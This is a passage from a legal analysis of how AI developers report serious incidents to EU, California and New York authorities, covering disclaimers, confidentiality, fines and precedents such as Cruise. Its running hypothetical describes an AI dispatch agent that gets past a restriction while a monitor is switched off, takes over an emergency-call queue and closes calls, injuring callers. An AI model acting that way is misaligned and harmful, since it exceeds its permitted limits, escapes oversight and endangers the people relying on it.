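Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the non-admission clause keeps filing from looking like a concession, and that this helps explain why OpenAI reported the wiki episode. That is possible, but OpenAI has not said why it reported, and a company that expects the press to reveal an event has a good reason to report it even without such a clause.

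The disclaimer at the end of the draft high-risk template is broader. Submitting the report "does not represent a conclusion" by the provider or the authority that the content is complete or accurate, that the system failed "in any manner", or that it caused or contributed to the incident. The wording closely resembles that of the EU's form for medical device incidents. The part about causation is the most valuable to Larkfield, which may have to report while it still doubts the causal link.

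Directly below the disclaimer, however, the person submitting the report must affirm that the information is "correct to the best of my knowledge". The two statements are compatible, because Larkfield may turn out to be wrong as long as it does not write something it knows to be untrue. The disclaimer also concerns only what *submission* means. In the final report the provider must give its evaluation of the root causes and its conclusion. If Larkfield concludes that the missing monitor let the agent take over the queue, a disclaimer about submission will not make that conclusion neutral. The disclaimer therefore helps most with a first report full of guesses. It is also only part of a draft, and the Commission could still change it.

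The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025 as a means of demonstrating compliance with Article 55, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. In act legal's account, the Commission makes clear there too that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. This statement is more useful than the recital, because the Commission enforces Article 55 and could hardly argue later that a filing proves a breach by itself. The firm adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle holds in practice, and that one would expect the template to have a field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. Larkfield should write "initial report" at the top in any case, so that nobody later mistakes its early guesses for conclusions.

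California's and New York's statutes contain no non-admission clause for incident reports, and neither does the Cal OES page that links to its reporting portal. This gap is awkward because these are the two jurisdictions where a developer must argue in writing that its event fits a legal definition. Section 1427 of New York's act, in the State Senate's text, comes closest. It provides that nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that another person or factor may be responsible for harm from a critical safety incident. Larkfield could therefore report the Sacramento injury and later blame the ambulance service. But the provision preserves only arguments about responsibility for harm. It does not help a company that has to explain why its monitor was off, and it does not cover smaller developers.

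Larkfield can write its own disclaimer on a state form. This does no harm and makes its intention clear, but neither statute requires the attorney general or a judge to give the disclaimer any effect.

### Wrong reports, corrections and good faith

A company that writes about a complicated failure within three days will get some things wrong. California and New York accept amended reports but do not require them. Under the code, a signatory must update its information in each four-weekly report and cover all nine items in the final one. New York may adopt a similar requirement, because its AI office can consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident.

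Neither state's law makes an amended report replace the original. Suppose Larkfield's first report blames a software update, and in April its engineers find that the update was harmless. If Larkfield leaves the report uncorrected, it has not clearly broken any rule about amendments. Repeating the error in its next summary for the state office would be riskier, because that would be a new statement and Larkfield would now know it was false.

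California and New York both ban some false statements, in nearly identical terms. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with its framework. The ban is in the section on published documents, but its wording is general enough to cover incident reports. McGuireWoods puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

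The ban on false statements is narrow because the statutes define catastrophic risk narrowly. Suppose Larkfield wrote that the caller in Sacramento waited forty minutes when she waited three hours. That would be false but arguably not about catastrophic risk or the framework, so the attorney general would have to argue that a false report does not satisfy the duty to report, or rely on other laws against deceiving officials. A false claim that the monitor was running would clearly fall under the ban, because Larkfield committed to the monitor in its framework.

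The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Larkfield would probably meet both conditions if its engineers sincerely blamed the software update after checking the logs they could get in 72 hours. If the person drafting the report never asked the engineers about the monitor, she might be sincere, but her statement would be hard to call reasonable. The exception is probably meant for early mistakes like the engineers', and a developer that wants to rely on it should record what it checked before filing.

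The exception protects the statement, not the conduct it describes. Neither an honest mistake about the software update nor a fully accurate report would excuse Larkfield for leaving the monitor off, or for filing on 27 March when the deadline was 25 March. The exception is unnecessary for a true statement, and neither state has a similar good-faith defense for breaking one's own framework. Lawyers who tell a client that SB 53 "protects good-faith reports" therefore overstate the protection.

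In the EU, signatories must report "to the best of their knowledge", which likewise leaves room for honest error. The AI Act's express penalties for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information apply to answers to official requests. A provider that sends a misleading incident report would more likely be accused of failing to fulfil its reporting duty.

### Cruise's reports of October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, has shown how expensive an incomplete report can be. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

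The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report such crashes within a day and update the report after ten days. Cruise sent both reports on time. Both described the collision but omitted the dragging, although Cruise employees knew about it by the next morning.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the complete video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the video in several meetings, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that staff had not described the dragging aloud. It blamed poor leadership and bad judgment more than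 a plan to deceive.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, with extra reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told officials or left out, not for the collision. Cruise's other losses were much larger. It stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024. The dragging itself caused part of that damage, so nobody can say how much of it a complete first report would have prevented.

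The omission also defeated the purpose of reporting. Another driver had caused the first impact, and a company that wanted to look blameless naturally concentrated on that. But Cruise's software alone caused the pullover, so that was the part of the accident other makers of driverless cars most needed to check. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change the pullover behavior.

Developers of AI agents can learn more from the Cruise case about false reports than about honest ones. Cruise's employees already knew the facts that its reports got wrong, so the authorities never had to decide how to treat a company whose early guesses proved wrong.

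### One fact, drafted three ways

Larkfield must tell several authorities that its monitor was off from 3 to 20 March. A nervous lawyer might send the following text.

> On 20 March 2028 our dispatch product had a service irregularity that affected several calls. Service has since returned to normal.

This draft is too thin for any of the regimes because it leaves out the injuries, the agent and the monitor, all of which Larkfield knows about. "Returned to normal" is also misleading if normal includes seventeen days without the monitor. A vague account may not prevent further questions from officials. After OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information about their incidents, the AI Office asked them for more, with questions on security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews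 report. Those disclosures were not formal incident reports, so the comparison is loose. But a company that has to answer such a request is in a weaker position, because the Act's penalties for incomplete answers now apply.

A better version for the EU, on 24 March, would be accurate and would separate what Larkfield knows from what it does not.

> This is an initial report. On 20 March 2028 our agent got past a restriction, took over a dispatch queue and closed several emergency calls as duplicates. Two callers, in Ghent and Sacramento, later suffered permanent injuries. We do not yet know whether faster ambulances would have prevented the injuries. Logs we reviewed on 22 March show that an employee switched off a monitoring program on 3 March for a test and that it was still off on 20 March. We do not yet know whether the monitor would have stopped the agent. We recommend that ambulance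 services disconnect the agent. We will update this report by 21 April.

Every sentence in the report either gives a fact with its source or states a gap. Larkfield does not name the employee, since her name would add nothing to the warning and could expose her personally. It says neither that it broke its framework nor that it followed it. For a New York report, it would shorten this text and add that the facts support a reasonable belief that it lost control of the agent and that this contributed to the Sacramento injury. Careful wording cannot avoid giving an attorney general the most important fact about the monitor.

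Somebody who feels guilty, or who believes that total contrition will impress the authorities, might write this instead.

> Through our negligence we violated our safety framework and recklessly left the agent without supervision. This caused permanent injuries to two people, which we should have foreseen.

"Negligence", "violated" and "recklessly" are legal conclusions that no form requires, and the ambulance services learn nothing from them about what to disconnect. The draft is less informative than the bounded one because it omits the dates, what the agent did and the monitor. It may also be inaccurate. If the doctors in Ghent later find that a prompt ambulance would have made no difference, Larkfield will have confessed in writing to an injury it did not cause.

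## After filing in the European Union: who holds the report and how it affects fines

Larkfield sends its first two EU reports on 24 March 2028. One concerns the agent, which is a high-risk system because the AI Act lists sorting emergency calls as a high-risk use. The other concerns the model the agent runs on. Both go to the AI Office, which also investigates companies and prepares fines against them. A company that had built the same agent on another company's model would report to a national authority, which would also investigate companies and prepare fines.

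### Where each report goes

| Report about | First recipient | Who else learns of it | Who can fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office | National authorities, where appropriate | Commission |
| A high-risk system built on the provider's own model | AI Office | Market surveillance authority where the provider or its legal representative is | AI Office |
| Most other high-risk systems | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Commission, immediately | National authority or court |

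For reports in the middle row, the omnibus added Article 75(1a), which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The AI Office must promptly pass "the relevant information" to one national authority, in the country where the provider or its representative is. If Larkfield's representative is in Dublin, the office must tell Irish officials about the injury in Ghent, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to tell Belgian officials. Even when one company makes both the model and the system, national authorities still supervise some systems, including those for critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice.

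For reports on models, the AI Act also provides for notice to national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes. Only the Commission can punish a breach of the rules on models, and it must entrust that work to the AI Office.

Suppose instead that a Belgian software company had built the dispatch agent on Larkfield's model. The company would report the incident to the Belgian market surveillance authority, which has seven days to take appropriate measures. The authority must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts. If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them. Once a year, it must report to the Commission and to competition authorities any information it finds that may matter for competition law.

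The AI Office can also pass information to the Belgian authority. If the authority cannot finish its investigation without knowing more about the underlying model, it can ask the Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. A frank report from Larkfield about its model could therefore help a national authority build a case against one of Larkfield's customers.

It is uncertain how well the national route will work. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the split between the Commission and the member states as a hybrid model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

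### What Article 78 keeps confidential

Article 78 is the AI Act's confidentiality rule. It binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (the organizations that certify some high-risk systems) and anyone else involved in applying the act. They must respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work, and the article lists the interests they should protect in particular:

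- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets
- the effective implementation of the act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings
- classified information

Article 78's list of protected interests does not include Larkfield's interest in avoiding punishment. Larkfield can rely on the protection of its business information, but the article also protects administrative proceedings, which include fining cases. It therefore also keeps Larkfield's report secret for the benefit of the officials building a case against the company. Recital 167 in the act's preamble also mentions the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings.

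Paragraph 4 leaves the authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. It also preserves duties to provide information under the criminal law of the member states, which could matter for the injury in Ghent. Carelessly injuring someone is an offence in Belgium, and Belgian officials who learn of an offence through their work have to inform the public prosecutor. If the AI Office shared the report with a Belgian authority, the confidentiality rule would probably not keep it from a prosecutor.

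Under paragraph 5, the Commission and the member states may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have suitable confidentiality arrangements. Larkfield's lawyers should find out whether any arrangement covers American regulators, because the EU report mentions the monitor and the state reports might not.

Article 78 also requires officials to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Larkfield could argue that this limits how the AI Office may use its report, since the Office obtained the report as a warning and should delete it when the danger has passed. The argument is weak, because the Commission's draft guidance lists accountability as well as early warning among the purposes of Article 73. The AI Office also has five years from the day a breach ends to fine a company over a system the Office supervises,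 so it could have a use for Larkfield's report until March 2033.

Journalists can ask the Commission for the report under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission must refuse if releasing the report would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. Such secrecy can mislead even people close to the subject. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Commission officials said OpenAI had informed them privately before the public knew. Benifei and the officials could both be sincere if nobody had told him about that notice.

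The secrecy partly ends if the AI Office finds that Larkfield broke the rules governing its agent. The Office must then publish the company's name, the main content of the decision and any penalty, while taking into account the need to protect confidential information. The caller in Ghent could learn from the published decision that the monitor was off.

She may not have to wait that long, because Article 78 does not cover Larkfield's own copy. The EU's new product liability directive applies to software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires that national courts be able to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible claim.

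### Whether officials may use the report as evidence

The AI Act does not restrict the use of incident reports. Article 75a(8) looks most like a restriction, because it limits the use of information that the AI Office collects with its investigative powers over AI systems to "the purpose of this Regulation". This would stop the office from using Larkfield's answers in a competition case, but not from using them to punish breaches of the AI Act, which is one of the act's purposes. The limit also does not cover Larkfield's report, because the company sends it under Article 75, not Article 75a.

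Article 75d, however, lets a company under investigation see the AI Office's file, except for confidential material and internal documents, and provides that nothing in these rules prevents the office from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement".

Under Article 57 of the AI Act, companies can test AI systems in a "regulatory sandbox", a program that an authority supervises. If a company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not fine it under the act, although it remains liable for any damage. The act has no similar protection for companies that report incidents.

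The act also does not bar derivative use, in which a regulator uses a report to find other evidence. The AI Office can open an investigation into Larkfield's agent if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and one sentence in the report about a monitor that was off for seventeen days would probably be enough. The office could then order Larkfield to preserve its data, demand the logs and inspect its offices. If Larkfield ignored a formal decision ordering it to answer, the office could impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The act itself does not limit these demands, but general EU principles against self-incrimination might limit some of them.

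The office can also settle the case by making Larkfield's commitments binding, if they would bring the company into compliance. Larkfield might, for example, commit to a monitor that no single employee can switch off. The office may reopen the case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so Larkfield could later lose its settlement because of a vague first report.

### Fines over a high-risk system

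Article 99 caps fines for breaches of a provider's main duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €2 billion, Larkfield could be fined up to €60 million. Leaving the monitor off would probably count as such a breach, because providers must manage the risks of their high-risk systems and design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

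The duty to report incidents is not on the list of duties in Article 99(4), so on a literal reading a provider could not be fined under that paragraph for hiding an incident. Article 16 narrows this gap. It is on the list, and through it providers must have procedures for reporting serious incidents and must inform the authorities when they learn that a system presents a risk. Member states must also lay down penalties for every kind of infringement, so a national law can punish a missing report directly.

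The omnibus removed the gap for companies under the AI Office. Article 75c(4) applies the same ceiling to a breach of "any applicable provision of this Regulation", including those that Article 99(4) leaves out. Larkfield therefore risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover for hiding the incident in Ghent. The Belgian software company's risk for not reporting it depends partly on Belgian law.

When officials decide whether to fine and how much, they must consider ten factors "as appropriate", and the AI Office has to apply the same list. Three could help a company that reports:

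- cooperation with the authorities to remedy the infringement and limit its effects
- steps to reduce the harm to the people affected
- how the infringement became known, "in particular whether, and if so to what extent, the operator notified the infringement"

The last of these refers to notifying an *infringement*, which is different from notifying an incident. Describing only the closed calls and the injuries would tell the AI Office about an incident, while adding that the monitor was off would also reveal the infringement. Larkfield can argue that the words "to what extent" entitle a fuller report to more credit.

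But a fuller report also supplies reasons for a higher fine. Officials must weigh how long the breach lasted (seventeen days, according to the report), the company's technical and organizational measures, and whether the breach was intentional or negligent. An account of how one engineer switched off the monitor and nobody noticed helps them judge all three. Article 99 sets no percentage for credit, so Larkfield's board cannot know when it files whether candor will reduce the fine by more than the extra facts increase it.

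Someone else may report the incident before Larkfield does. A deployer, meaning an organization that uses a high-risk system, must inform the provider and then the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. The ambulance service in Ghent would have to do this. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has also launched one tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. If an engineer at Larkfield uses the whistleblower tool on 21 March, the office will already know about the infringement when Larkfield's report arrives three days later. A company that waits for its lawyers to finish may therefore lose credit for reporting the infringement first.

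### Fines over a general-purpose model

The rule for model providers sets the same maximum fine but lists fewer factors for deciding the amount. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" broke the rules. When setting the amount, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality and appropriateness, and any commitments the provider made in a code of practice or in earlier talks with the Commission. Article 101 does not mention cooperation or self-reporting.

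The AI Office must therefore take Larkfield's openness into account, as appropriate, if it fines the company over the agent, but no such rule applies if the Commission fines the company over the model. The Commission could still reward honesty by treating a lower fine as proportionate, but Larkfield couldn't insist on it.

Larkfield would have a better defense on the substance. Model providers must assess and mitigate *systemic* risks, and Larkfield could argue that a missing monitor on one dispatch product had little to do with them. This defense is hard to reconcile with the report, in which Larkfield tells the AI Office that its model was involved in a serious incident.

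Model providers also face higher maximum fines for false answers. A company that gives misleading information about a high-risk system in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For a misleading reply about a model, Article 101 allows a fine up to its full maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

### How the Commission treats signatories

Article 101 does not specify whether commitments in a code raise or lower the fine, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers treat them as a possible mitigating factor. Incident reporting is one of the code's commitments, so a signatory that reports on time may get some indirect credit. A signatory that misses the code's deadlines would have trouble using its signature as evidence of good faith.

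The Commission made a more generous promise when it published the code in July 2025. For the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and would not accuse them of breaking the AI Act. This protected signatories less than it might seem to, because the Commission had no power to fine model providers before 2 August 2026, the day the promise expired. The promise also concerned incomplete implementation, so it did not give signatories immunity for everything a report might reveal.

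The promise could still matter for events in that first year, including the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. As a signatory, OpenAI could ask the Commission to apply the promise to any shortcomings in its reporting of the attack. Meta could not ask the same for its own conduct because, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes, it did not sign. The Commission has not said how it would treat old incidents that come to light now.

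Larkfield, which has its incident in 2028, cannot rely on the promise. Its treatment would depend on the Commission's general attitude. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, but outsiders are pressing the Commission in opposite directions. Researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president urging it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". One of the organizers, Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. President Trump has accused the EU of "robbing" American companies with its fines under another digital law.

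### From a report to a fine

If the AI Office wants to know more after reading Larkfield's model report, it can start an informal dialogue or go straight to a formal request under Article 91 for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can then request measures, including withdrawing the model from the market.

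Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has adopted detailed rules for model evaluations and fining proceedings. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the draft would have given a company at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, in a reply of no more than 50 pages. It would also have let the Commission reopen a closed case "at any time", for example if a model's systemic risks changed significantly. Under such a rule, Larkfield's report could still be used as evidence after the Commission had dropped the matter. CCIA Europe, an industry association, asked for stronger rights of defence in its *Response to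 AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026). A company facing a case should check the final limits in the adopted text, which is available on EUR-Lex.

The AI Office used its new power to request information within weeks of receiving it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety and security, including outside evaluation and monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

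The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which a lawyer could easily misread as optional. Under the rules for AI *systems*, a company may ignore a simple request, although it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. But Article 91 requires model providers to supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows fines if they don't.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted that the requests came only weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI developers. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions, although Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. If OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, as Bot Mutiny reported, this would look like derivative use in practice,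 but it would not prove that disclosure made things worse for them, because the AI Office could have asked the same questions from press coverage of the attacks. The requests are also only a preliminary step, which the office uses, according to Mondaq, before it opens formal proceedings.

### What data-breach notifications have earned

No published decision has yet weighed an AI incident report in setting a fine, so the best evidence comes from data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization responsible for personal data must notify the authority of a data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The GDPR's list of factors for setting fines includes whether the company reported the infringement, in almost the same words as Article 99(7) of the AI Act.

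The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, interpreted this factor in its 2023 guidelines on calculating fines. If a company reveals an infringement on its own initiative, before the authority hears of it, the authority may count this in the company's favor. If the law required the notification, the authority should treat it as neutral. The Board takes the same view of ordinary cooperation, which the GDPR also requires. Its predecessor reached a similar conclusion in 2017 and added that a company that carelessly failed to notify all the details might deserve a heavier penalty.

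Decisions in individual cases have varied more than the guidelines suggest.

| Company | Authority and year | How it reported | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knuddels, a German chat site | Baden-Württemberg, 2018 | Promptly, then cooperated closely | €20,000 |
| British Airways | United Kingdom, 2020 | Promptly | £20 million |
| Twitter | Ireland, 2020 | Late, with inadequate records | €450,000 |
| Booking.com | Netherlands, 2021 | 22 days late | €475,000 |
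| Meta | Ireland, 2024 | Left out required information | €251 million |

Twitter and Booking.com were fined only for reporting violations, and the fines were small for companies of their size. After a 2018 breach that affected about 29 million Facebook accounts, the Irish authority fined Meta €240 million for the way it had designed the feature that the attackers exploited and €11 million, less than a twentieth of the total, for gaps in the notification and in Meta's records.

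The UK authority started British Airways' fine at £30 million and reduced it by 20% for several mitigating factors, including the airline's prompt notice to customers and authorities. It did not put a separate value on the notice. It then subtracted another £4 million because of the pandemic.

The Knuddels case shows how lenient an authority can be. The company had stored its users' passwords in plain text, yet the regulator praised its openness and quick security improvements. But German law has a special limit on using a breach notification against the company that made it, so the case is weak evidence for what would happen elsewhere.

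A table of fines also leaves out the companies that reported a breach and heard nothing more. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 breach notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, and authorities fine only a small fraction of these companies, so a routine notification is fairly safe. AI incident reports will probably be much rarer, and an official who receives five a year will read each one closely, including Larkfield's.

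The Board's guidelines do not bind the AI Office or the authorities that enforce the AI Act, but they are likely to be influential because the two laws use similar wording and some of the same officials will apply both. Under Article 74, member states must normally make their data-protection authorities responsible for high-risk AI in areas such as policing, migration and the courts.

If the AI Office adopts the Board's approach, Larkfield will get no credit for its report of 24 March, since the AI Act required it. It might get some for anything the law did not require, such as a root-cause analysis delivered weeks early. Larkfield would have had its best chance of credit if its staff had noticed the missing monitor on 10 March, before anyone was hurt, and told the AI Office. They would then have revealed an infringement when there had been no incident, quite possibly before any duty to report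 had arisen.

There is a reasonable argument that a required report should not affect the fine, since a company should not earn a discount for obeying the law. The argument is weaker where the authority would not have found out without the company. If an honest report gives the authority evidence but earns no discount, the company's main reason to file is fear of a separate fine for not reporting.

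### Which of the five protections exist

EU law requires officials to keep Larkfield's report confidential, but they may share it with each other and use it to prove a breach. The only non-admission clauses are weak ones in the code's recital and the Commission's templates. Larkfield could receive mitigation credit for the agent under Article 99(7), but the size of the credit is not fixed, and a compulsory report may not qualify. For the model, any credit is entirely at the Commission's discretion. The AI Act does not bar authorities from using an incident report, or evidence derived from it, against the company that filed it.

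## After filing in California and New York: the route to the attorney general and the courts

Larkfield reports to New York's AI office, DIGIT, by 25 March 2028 and to California's Office of Emergency Services by 6 April. Neither office can fine the company over the incident. In each state, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, by suing, so Larkfield's lawyers will want to know how easily a report can reach the attorney general from the receiving office. They will also be concerned about the injured caller in Sacramento, whose lawyers can obtain the report without help from any official.

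### From the receiving office to the attorney general

Under the California reporting section that CounselStack reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The section does not name the attorney general as a recipient, but the emergency office could easily call the attorney general's department an appropriate agency, since it is a state agency and enforces the act. The legislature must also have expected the attorney general to hold some incident reports, or it would not have allowed that official to pass them on. Still, the section gives the attorney general no right to receive them, so the emergency office could keep Larkfield's report to itself.

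Before transmitting a report, the sender must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Larkfield can cite this requirement when asking the office to hold back technical details. But the list does not include the risk that the recipient will sue, and the office may still transmit the report after considering the listed risks.

New York's office has a wider power to pass on reports. Under the act's text, from the New York State Senate, it must consider sending them to the attorney general "as appropriate", but it can decide not to. The act suggests that it weigh the severity of the incident and any continuing risk, among other things. Larkfield's incident left two people with permanent injuries, so its lawyers should expect the office to send the report.

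| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Possible recipients | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Any "other governmental entities" |
| Attorney general | Not named as a recipient | The office must consider sending reports |
| Trade secrets and security | The sender must strongly consider them | The office may consider them |
| Documents it can pass on | Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments |

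New York's office can share documents with agencies outside the state. It could send Larkfield's report to California's attorney general on 26 March, eleven days before Larkfield's California deadline. It can also pass on large developers' summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. California's list of documents does not include these summaries, and California's office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

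Neither office appears to have published criteria for deciding when to pass a report on. New York's office could adopt criteria as rules under section 1429, but it does not appear to have made any rules as of November 2026. Developers could learn from such a rule when to expect a transfer, but it could not guarantee that the attorney general won't sue, because the power to sue comes from the act itself.

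Both offices may also let developers comply by reporting under an equivalent federal rule. New York would still require the developer to send its office a copy of each report when filing it federally. California has no such requirement, so its office might learn less. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local covered the subject in September 2026, so this option has had little practical effect.

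An attorney general who already knows about an incident doesn't need the receiving office. California's can issue investigative subpoenas, which are orders to hand over documents or answer questions before any lawsuit, and New York's has similar powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used one against OpenAI at the end of September 2026, after opening a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. His office also asked anyone with information about similar incidents to contact it (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI had already announced that attack. The transfer matters more for an incident like Larkfield's, which the press may not notice, because the attorney general otherwise might not learn that there is something to subpoena.

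### Who was first meant to receive the reports

Both states originally planned to send reports straight to the attorney general, who brings the lawsuits. According to a July 2025 committee analysis by the California State Assembly, California's bill at that time made the attorney general responsible for setting up the reporting channel, reviewing the reports and suing. By September, the bill had given the first two jobs to the Office of Emergency Services.

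The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to report to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Later amendments removed the attorney general as a direct recipient. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* describes these amendments only as a transfer of oversight from the division to the Department of Financial Services.

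| Version | Recipient of incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, July 2025 | Attorney general | Unspecified, then $10 million |
| California, final | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, as first passed | Attorney general and homeland security division | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York, final | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |

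The record gives little support for the idea that California's legislators moved the reports from the attorney general to an emergency office to separate warnings from punishment. That motive would help Larkfield, because a lawyer could then argue that legislators never meant the reports to serve as evidence. But the California State Assembly's September analysis lists the ways in which legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, and the change of recipient is not on the list. An emergency office is also a better place to send a warning, because its staff can call ambulance services at night, which the attorney general's lawyers don't usually do.

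Other changes on that list affect how much the attorney general will learn. The July bill covered any theft of model weights and any loss of control that damaged property. The final law covers these only if someone is hurt, so there will be fewer reports. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. An auditor could have found Larkfield's missing monitor without an accident happening first. With no audits, an incident report may be the first record of it.

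In New York, the reports now go to a department with a history of enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. It also describes the department's enforcement authority under the act as broad. Under the final text, however, the office itself can fine large developers only over the disclosure statement they must file to operate in the state and the fees they owe. The fine for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. Davis Polk is more precise, saying that the office enforces certain provisions against large developers and the attorney general enforces others. Larkfield's incident falls under the provisions that the attorney general enforces.

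An attorney general who receives Larkfield's report can also use the disclosure statement to find out whom to call, because it must name three contacts to take questions from the office and other governmental entities.

### What the attorney general can sue for

Section 1427 of New York's act lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty if a large frontier developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires
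- makes a false or misleading statement that the act bans (an exception protects reasonable statements made in good faith)
- fails to report an incident
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework

California's list, in section 22757.15 of its Business and Professions Code, is essentially the same, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) mentions only the first three items. A compliance officer relying on that summary would miss the violation that an honest incident report is most likely to reveal.

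To win a case about Larkfield's framework, the attorney general has to prove that Larkfield is a large frontier developer, that its framework contained a commitment and that Larkfield did not keep it. The attorney general can prove the first from Larkfield's accounts, the second from its website and the third from its report, which gives the dates on which the monitor was off. No engineer has to testify about how the agent works. Larkfield can't quietly rewrite the framework afterwards, because it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

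Both acts define a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so Larkfield could still argue that a monitor on a dispatch product is too remote from a risk of more than fifty deaths. But Larkfield chose to put the promise in its framework, and the penalty clause covers any failure to comply with the framework, whether or not the failure was deliberate or hurt anyone. Under section 1427, the severity of the violation affects only the amount of the penalty.

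A developer that promises "appropriate monitoring" is harder to sue than one that promises to check every action, as Larkfield did. California leaves more room for vague promises. It requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A company that publishes one framework for both states has to meet New York's standard, and the extra detail gives California's attorney general more promises to check.

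A state has few other ways to discover that a developer has broken a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California's law for offering no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter federal rules, but it describes the gap accurately, and a truthful incident report partly fills it.

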